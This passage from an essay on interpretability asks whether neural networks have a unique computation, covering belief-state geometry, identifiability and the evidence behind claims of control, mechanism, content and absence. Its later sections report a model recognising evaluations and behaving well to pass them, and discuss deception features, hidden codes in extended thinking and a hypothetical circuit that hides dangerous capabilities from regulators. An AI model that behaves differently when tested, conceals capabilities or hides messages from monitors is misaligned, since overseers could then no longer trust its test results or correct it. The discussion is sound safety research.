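Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a simple process as an illustration. It produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which of the three steps comes next, but can assign probabilities to them. Such a list of probabilities is called a belief state, though it needn't belong to a mind. With each new digit, the reader updates the list as follows:

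η′ = ηT<sub>x</sub> / (sum of the entries of ηT<sub>x</sub>)

Here η is the old list, x is the new digit, and T<sub>x</sub> is a table of the chances that each step produces x and leads to each other step. To update the list, we multiply each step's probability by its chance of producing x, move the result to the step that follows, and rescale the new list so that it sums to 1.

| Digits seen | Next step is "0" | Next step is "1" | Next step is random | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
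|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The next digit is equally uncertain in all three rows, but the uncertainty about the digit after that differs between rows. A good predictor has to distinguish the three rows even though doing so doesn't change its next prediction.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on other processes and looked for the belief states in their activations. In one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers used linear regression to find the plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream that best matched the predicted points, and the same fractal appeared there, emerging gradually during training. The fractal was still clear when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest,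 but it collapsed to a point at the centre when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

Another process has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between these states in the transformer closely matched the predicted distances (R² = 0.95). Differences in next-token predictions explained them much less well (R² = 0.31). Here no single layer contained the whole pattern, so the researchers had to combine activations from all layers to find it.

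The evidence is unusually strong for work of this kind because the theory specified the pattern before anyone looked inside the network. But it relies on a probe, so it has the weakness that Darade and Thorat exposed. Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether the transformers update these belief states by a recognisable procedure. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses this by proposing an algorithm that attention could use for a restricted form of updating.

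The causal states also come from the data, so they show what any optimal predictor must distinguish, but not everything that a given network distinguishes. A transformer that also stored every past token would have the same causal states as one that didn't, much as the network that counts in fours has the same smallest automaton as one that switches between two states. Two transformers could also have the same causal states but compute them in different steps.

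Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the 36-state task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so good predictions don't require a linear representation. When training produces one anyway, that is evidence about how networks learn, and so gives some independent support to linear alignment maps.

The smallest machine for a process depends on the type of machine allowed, so researchers have to choose a type first. Infinitely many machines with hidden states can produce the same sequences, and a machine that generates a process is often much smaller than the ε-machine needed to predict it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes that more general machines, whose matrix entries needn't be ordinary probabilities, can represent some processes more compactly.

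Real networks aren't optimal either. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) studies a task in which the only useful thing to track is the running odds that a hidden cause is present. Computational mechanics identifies those odds as the canonical state, but doesn't predict whether a trained transformer will treat unseen sequences in the same way. The paper bases that prediction on a separate hypothesis that transformers give similar activations to similar canonical states.

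The processes that Shai and colleagues studied had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, an exact list of probabilities would have more entries than the residual stream has dimensions, so a language model would have to compress it. The theory doesn't yet specify which distinctions the model should lose.

### Which re-descriptions keep the variables intact?

Identifiability theorems prove that, under assumptions about how data arise, a method will recover the hidden factors behind the data, apart from certain harmless differences. Often one factor takes up a block of several coordinates, and the theorem fixes the block but not the coordinates inside it. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask whether this freedom can change an algorithm we have matched to the blocks.

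They prove that it can't. If each variable of the algorithm corresponds to one block, we can re-describe the inside of each block in any invertible way, then reorder the coordinates, and the algorithm will still match. They also prove that any re-description that mixes blocks in another way will break the match with at least one algorithm the blocks could support, even if it preserves the match with a particular one.

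For example, suppose two blocks each hold one binary digit, x1 and x2. We can re-describe them as y1, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 otherwise, and y2, which equals x2. This re-description is reversible, but recovering x1 now requires both y1 and y2. Setting x1 to 0 now means copying the value of y2 into y1, rather than setting one variable to a fixed value.

This is almost the same trick as in the strange circuit that Geiger and colleagues describe, where someone recovers the second pair's result by comparing the first pair's result with the verdict. If the circuit's two physical parts are the blocks, that re-description mixes them, which gives a precise reason to doubt that the circuit contains the three-step algorithm. But if the three-step algorithm's variables are the blocks, the description in terms of physical parts mixes them. The theorem takes the blocks as given, so we need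 another reason to prefer the physical parts, such as the fact that the rest of the circuit reads one and not the other.

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate their result with autoencoders trained on artificial data that had two separate pairs of hidden factors. They trained ten models alongside a reference model and kept the four that reproduced the data well enough. They then worked out edits in the reference model and translated them block by block into those four. The edited outputs had a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for the four models' ordinary reconstructions. The models had the same two-block structure as the data, so the experiment doesn't show how to find blocks in a language model.

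### Comparing classes of interpretations

If several interpretations always fit, we could try to identify the class they belong to instead of choosing one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They then test whether two networks share an interpretation without saying what it is:

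1. Change parts of each network that don't affect the task, to produce variants that should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Check whether a network's activations are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of the other network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can turn each into the other with little error.
3. Repeat this many times in both directions. If the networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a "congruity" score near 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

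Sun and Toneva first tried this on six transformers they had written by hand, so they knew which algorithm each one used. Each transformer decided whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10 once. Four sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each transformer. Variants of the same transformer had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting methods, and only 0.01 between sorting and counting. All the transformers were right at least 96% of the time, so the method distinguished algorithms that gave almost the same answers.

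Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. However, the families also differ in their training data and design, which could make activations less similar even if the algorithm were the same. Two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva can't explain.

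Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. The congruity between GPT-2 predicting ordinary next words and GPT-2 naming parts of speech was 0.48. That is higher than the average congruity between two ways of sorting the same list, although the two GPT-2 tasks seem much less alike.

The classes also depend on the earlier choices of level of detail and allowed alignment maps. Sun and Toneva describe two extremes. If we take the network itself as its interpretation and allow only one alignment map, nothing else implements that interpretation. If we use a single step from input to output and allow every map, any circuit that gives the same outputs implements it. Useful classes lie between these extremes. The method also requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter for the task, and Chen and colleagues' many circuits for GPT-2 show that this can be hard to settle.

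### Is a unique class enough for realism?

Narrowing a network's interpretations down to a single class would be enough for realism if the members of that class differed only in their labels. Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature, but this doesn't make temperature depend on the observer. Similarly, the neuron that computes AND or OR, depending on which voltage we call 1, has one behaviour that both descriptions express. The smallest automaton for telling odd from even is also unique except for its labels.

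Other differences go beyond labelling. Moving the threshold on Shagrir's three-range gate changes which voltages count as the same, so putting the AND and OR readings into one class would hide the difference between them. The doughnut and the disc from modular addition are a borderline case, because projecting the doughnut onto the disc loses information about the separate numbers being added.

We can always get a unique class by ignoring enough differences. If we ignored everything except inputs and outputs, every network would belong to exactly one class, but we would learn nothing from the class about the network's algorithm. A unique class supports realism only if we have a reason, independent of wanting a unique answer, to ignore the differences within it. In the small pair-matching network, we have such a reason because the second layer uses only the sum of the first two units.

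People still choose the level of detail and the permitted maps, as someone sympathetic to Searle could point out, but they can make these choices before examining a network and apply them to every network alike. Whether two networks then belong to the same class doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and a claim that a network runs a particular algorithm can turn out to be wrong. Putnam's mapping for the rock couldn't fail in this way, because he built it after the fact for each automaton.

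The uniqueness thesis says that the physical facts alone determine the computation, so it also requires every reasonable choice of maps to lead to the same class at a given level of detail. This may be true of the small pair-matching network, but it's less likely for a large trained network, where the grouping depends on how small a response we are willing to ignore.

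## Which interpretability claims need a unique computation?

If several descriptions of a network's computation still fit after the best available tests, a claim that holds under all of them doesn't require choosing between them. For example, under both the AND and OR readings of the two-input neuron, its output is high only when both inputs are high. The claim that the neuron "computes AND" depends on how the high and low values are labelled, so anyone who makes it has to defend that choice of labels.

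Interpretability researchers make at least six kinds of claim, which depend on uniqueness in different ways.

| Kind of claim | Typical form | Does it survive if several computations fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Changing this variable changes the output in this way | Yes |
| Prediction | The model will do this on new inputs | Yes, if the candidates agree about those inputs |
| Mechanism | The model does the task by X and not by Y | Not if X and Y are both among the candidates |
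| Content | This state represents deception | Only if the candidates give the state the same content |
| Absence | Nothing in the model does Z | Only if Z is missing from every candidate |
| Sameness | These two models work in the same way | Yes, if the standard of comparison is fixed in advance |

### Changing the output

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda's team, the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a "steering vector" for test recognition, a direction in the model's activations, while the model was running, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

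The claim that subtracting this vector has this effect on these tests can be true even if the network has no unique computation. The weights determine what happens after the subtraction, so every correct description of the network has to be consistent with the result. The rate would still be 8% if someone renamed the vector "suspicion".

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* makes a stronger claim, describing the method as inhibiting "internal representations of evaluation awareness". The vector might also have made the model less careful in general, in which case some of the 8% would be unrelated to recognising tests. Comparing its effect with the effects of random or unrelated vectors helps distinguish these explanations. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that successful steering gives researchers a way to influence a behaviour, but doesn't show that what they are steering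 is a variable the model uses.

### What different kinds of evidence support

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using a three-step ladder that Judea Pearl developed for causal questions. They apply it to a language model that refuses harmful requests:

1. Association: if activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, we can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. We can't say that the layer computes refusal.
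2. Intervention: if changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, we can say that the change has this effect on the prompts we tested. We can't say that we have found "the" refusal mechanism or that the change will work on new kinds of prompt.
3. Counterfactual: if the model answered a particular harmful prompt, we can ask which change would have made it refuse that time. The answer applies only to that prompt.

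Joshi and colleagues think that interpretability experiments rarely reach the third step, because that step requires a model of what to hold fixed. Their view seems too strict for raw activations, since a network's weights already provide such a model. In one of their examples, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". We can find out what it would have written if its fifth layer had held the activations for "The Colosseum is in" by running the prompt again with those activations inserted.

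The difficulty arises again when the question is about a concept. We can't work out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the danger until we decide which change in its activations counts as recognising danger. Which change counts can depend on the alignment map we use.

Evidence from the right step can also fit several answers, because changing different sets of components may have the same effect. How much this matters depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding the group of dimensions that holds a concept, while editing a piece of knowledge requires finding its individual elements.

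They also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Of the 185 they could score, 53.5% used wording that could imply stronger evidence than the method provided. Most often, researchers had intervention results but wrote that a model "encodes" something or that they had found "the circuit".

That figure is rough. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from", and the share falls to 47.0% if we exclude cases that rest entirely on such conventions. Seven language models classified the claims, and all of them agreed on the strength of the wording in only 34.4% of cases. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how people might read the claims, not whether the findings were wrong.

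### Predicting new behaviour

Joshi and colleagues praise the careful wording of a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes that monitor Google's Gemini models in production. Kramár and colleagues reported failures to generalise and a successful deployment, without claiming to have found out how Gemini works.

A probe can make good predictions even if many algorithms fit the model, as long as those algorithms lead to the same behaviour on the inputs the model will receive. Past success doesn't guarantee this, because two explanations of a network can agree on every test so far and disagree on the next one. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

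Nanda's team had expected probes built from a few sparse-autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, because people could understand what those probes were using. The team now says this seems to have been largely false. So a readable explanation isn't enough to make a prediction reliable, and the prediction also has to pass tests on new inputs.

### One task and thousands of analyses

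The 2025 claim that three language models add with the Clock algorithm is a mechanism claim, because it implies that they don't use some other method. If another method fits equally well by the same standards, the evidence doesn't support that implication. The evidence may still support a more general claim. For example, if both methods combine waves, we can still say that the models combine waves.

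In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested what happens to mechanism claims when analysts make different reasonable choices. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms. Mahale argues that a circuit is useful evidence for this documentation only if a second competent analyst using the same tool on the same model would file something compatible.

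The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and varied seven choices, taking every option from published software. For the study, Mahale wrote a program that turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file, though nobody filed the statements. Each statement covered whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

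The "flip rate" is the chance that two analyses lead to different statements. It was 73.2% overall. The last column gives the rate when both analysts make the same choice in that row but may differ in the other rows.

| Choice | Options | Flip rate if analysts agree on it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective used to find important connections | 7 | 70.2% |
| How to disable the other connections | 7 | 70.1% |
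| How to alter prompts to get replacement values | 4 | 70.9% |
| How to measure a circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
| Threshold a circuit must reach | 3 | 70.7% |
| Version of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

One of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit reached the threshold. The other 7,561 produced 3,218 different circuits. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections used by either one.

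The most common conclusion, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depended mainly on early layers and a distributed circuit. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it depended mainly on late layers and a sparse circuit. Mahale considers these contradictory. They do differ on which layers matter most, but the model might need both early and late layers, perhaps using the early ones to detect a repeated name and the late ones to select the other name.

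Different circuits could still be interchangeable if they did the same thing. To check this, Mahale compared which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but circuits with similar accuracy will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.015, so knowing which examples one circuit got right gave almost no information about which ones another got right.

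This is good evidence that the circuits weren't one mechanism described in different words. It doesn't show that GPT-2 contains thousands of mechanisms, because fragments of one large mechanism could also fail on different examples. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and a careful analyst might reject these because circuits of that size were right little more than half the time, which is close to guessing.

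The performance measure may partly explain why such small circuits qualified. More than half of the circuits came from analyses that used "comprehensiveness", which usually measures how much worse a model does without the circuit. Removing ten connections may be enough to disrupt a task even if those ten can't do it alone.

Circuit size affects the results in other ways too. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, so we can learn little from this agreement. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The method therefore finds some real structure, but analysts would still often disagree about which layers matter most.

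Mahale proposes that a provider file a statement only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses supports it. None of the statements met even the lowest threshold, 80%. The closest was a very simple statement for people affected by a decision. It had only two possible versions, and 72.9% of the analyses supported the more common one.

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m but hasn't run it. A provider could avoid much of the problem by filing a control claim, which would specify the connections, the method of removing them and the resulting drop in accuracy. Another analyst could check that claim exactly, but it wouldn't describe the system's general logic.

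### What a "deception" feature represents

Anthropic looked for sparse-autoencoder features related to deception in Claude Mythos Preview and used them to monitor transcripts from the later stages of its training, according to *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of the model's 2026 system card. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of that summary, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

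If people use a feature only to select transcripts to read, it doesn't matter much what the feature represents. They need only the prediction claim that it is active on enough of the worrying transcripts and not too many others. Saying that the feature is the model's representation of deception is a content claim, and several contents may fit the same activations.

Joshi and colleagues point out that the label researchers give a feature depends on which examples they compare. If the honest answers in their data are also more formal, the feature could represent either honesty or formality. Adding informal honest answers and formal dishonest ones would distinguish the two, though other possibilities might remain.

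Deception is especially hard to identify. Williams and colleagues report that, on the standard philosophical view, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. A model can write something false in a joke, in fiction or by mistake without deceiving anyone. Philosophers also disagree about whether language models have intentions.

Williams and colleagues also imagine three circuits that a search for deception might flag. One hides dangerous capabilities from regulators, another withholds public figures' home addresses, and the third withholds a diagnosis and directs the user to emergency care. All three conceal information, but a developer would probably want to remove only the first. The usual criteria for content depend on how a system uses a state, so they can't settle what the state represents while candidate descriptions of the computation imply different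 uses for it.

### Claiming that something isn't there

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". If this means only that certain tests found nothing new, it doesn't depend on how we describe the model's computation, but it is a much stronger claim if it is about the model itself.

A claim that a model lacks something is easier to overturn than a claim that it contains something. We can show that the model contains it with one acceptable description that includes it, but to show that the model lacks it we have to rule it out of every acceptable description, and one that nobody has tried might include it.

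In the small pair-matching network, for example, the first two neurons together represent whether the first pair matches. An auditor could label every first-layer neuron correctly and still conclude that the layer doesn't represent this, because none of the labels includes it.

Sparse autoencoders can miss things in a similar way. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that these methods leave a substantial part of the activations unexplained and can merge features that usually occur together. The lack of a "deception" entry in an autoencoder's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such variable.

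If every possible description were allowed, almost every claim that a variable is absent would be false, because a flexible enough map can recover almost any variable from a layer that preserves the input. Researchers therefore have to say which descriptions they are excluding.

Some absence claims are safe because they hold under every description. The small network's first layer has the same activations for the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1, so it is impossible to tell from that layer which of the two the network received, however the layer is described. Such proofs are harder for language models, because different inputs usually produce different activations in their layers.

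Interventions can sometimes help instead. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section called "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking". Extended thinking is text that the model writes before its answer, and it might contain a hidden code. Testing for specific codes wouldn't rule out others. But if we reworded the text and the model answered just as well, it couldn't have needed any code that the rewording destroyed, even one nobody had thought of. This would cover only the prompts we tested.

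### Comparing models

The Sonnet 4.5 system card also covers changes in the model's internal representations during training. A comparison like this can show that two versions of a model differ without requiring a unique account of what either one computes. If the same measurement gives different values for the two versions, every correct description of them must be consistent with that difference.

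Claiming that two models are the same is riskier, because a different measurement might distinguish them. The claim also has to specify a level of detail. For example, the small network and the version with altered output weights run the same three-step algorithm but respond differently to some interventions.

Still, a claim that two models perform the same computation doesn't always require a unique description of each. Once researchers fix which maps are permitted, they can test whether two models share an interpretation without choosing a particular interpretation, as Sun and Toneva did in 2026 with GPT-2 and Pythia models.

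### Is it enough for interpretability to be useful?

Nanda's team has largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses "proxy tasks", which give measurable results and should indicate progress towards making advanced AI safe. For much of 2024, the team judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely they reproduced activations. It now thinks it would have learned more by testing them on practical tasks.

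A pragmatist can therefore accept that several computations fit a model and ask only which description helps. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment supports this view because researchers showed, without first reverse-engineering the model, that a reassuring test result was misleading.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail at the real goal. They think sparse-autoencoder probes fail on new inputs because the training data didn't determine which features should generalise, and that stating a method's assumptions would help researchers predict such failures.

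Pragmatists could answer that they can add harder proxy tasks and keep whatever works. This is a good answer when the tests resemble the situations that matter and mistakes do little harm. It's less convincing when a model can recognise tests. Sonnet 4.5's original score of 0% could be explained by the model being safe or by it having noticed the tests. These explanations predict different behaviour outside the tests, but more tests of the same kind wouldn't have distinguished them.

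A similar problem arises if a developer removes a circuit that hides dangerous capabilities and then releases the model because the hiding mechanism is gone. The developer may have shown that removing the circuit stops the behaviour in tests, but is also assuming that no other circuit will hide the capabilities in new situations. Usefulness on the original tests can't establish that absence claim.

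In an interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he doesn't see a realistic way to understand models well enough for the "robust guarantees" some people want. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, summarises Nanda's hope as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. A monitor that did this could be very useful, but it might miss a dangerous concept.

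*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern about Anthropic's assessment that Opus 4.8 poses "very low" alignment risk. The essay argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

The standard of evidence for an interpretability claim should depend partly on how a developer uses the claim. If a developer delays a release to investigate because a "deception" feature activates, a wrong label mainly wastes time. If the developer skips other safeguards because the feature doesn't activate, a wrong or incomplete label could lead them to release a dangerous model.
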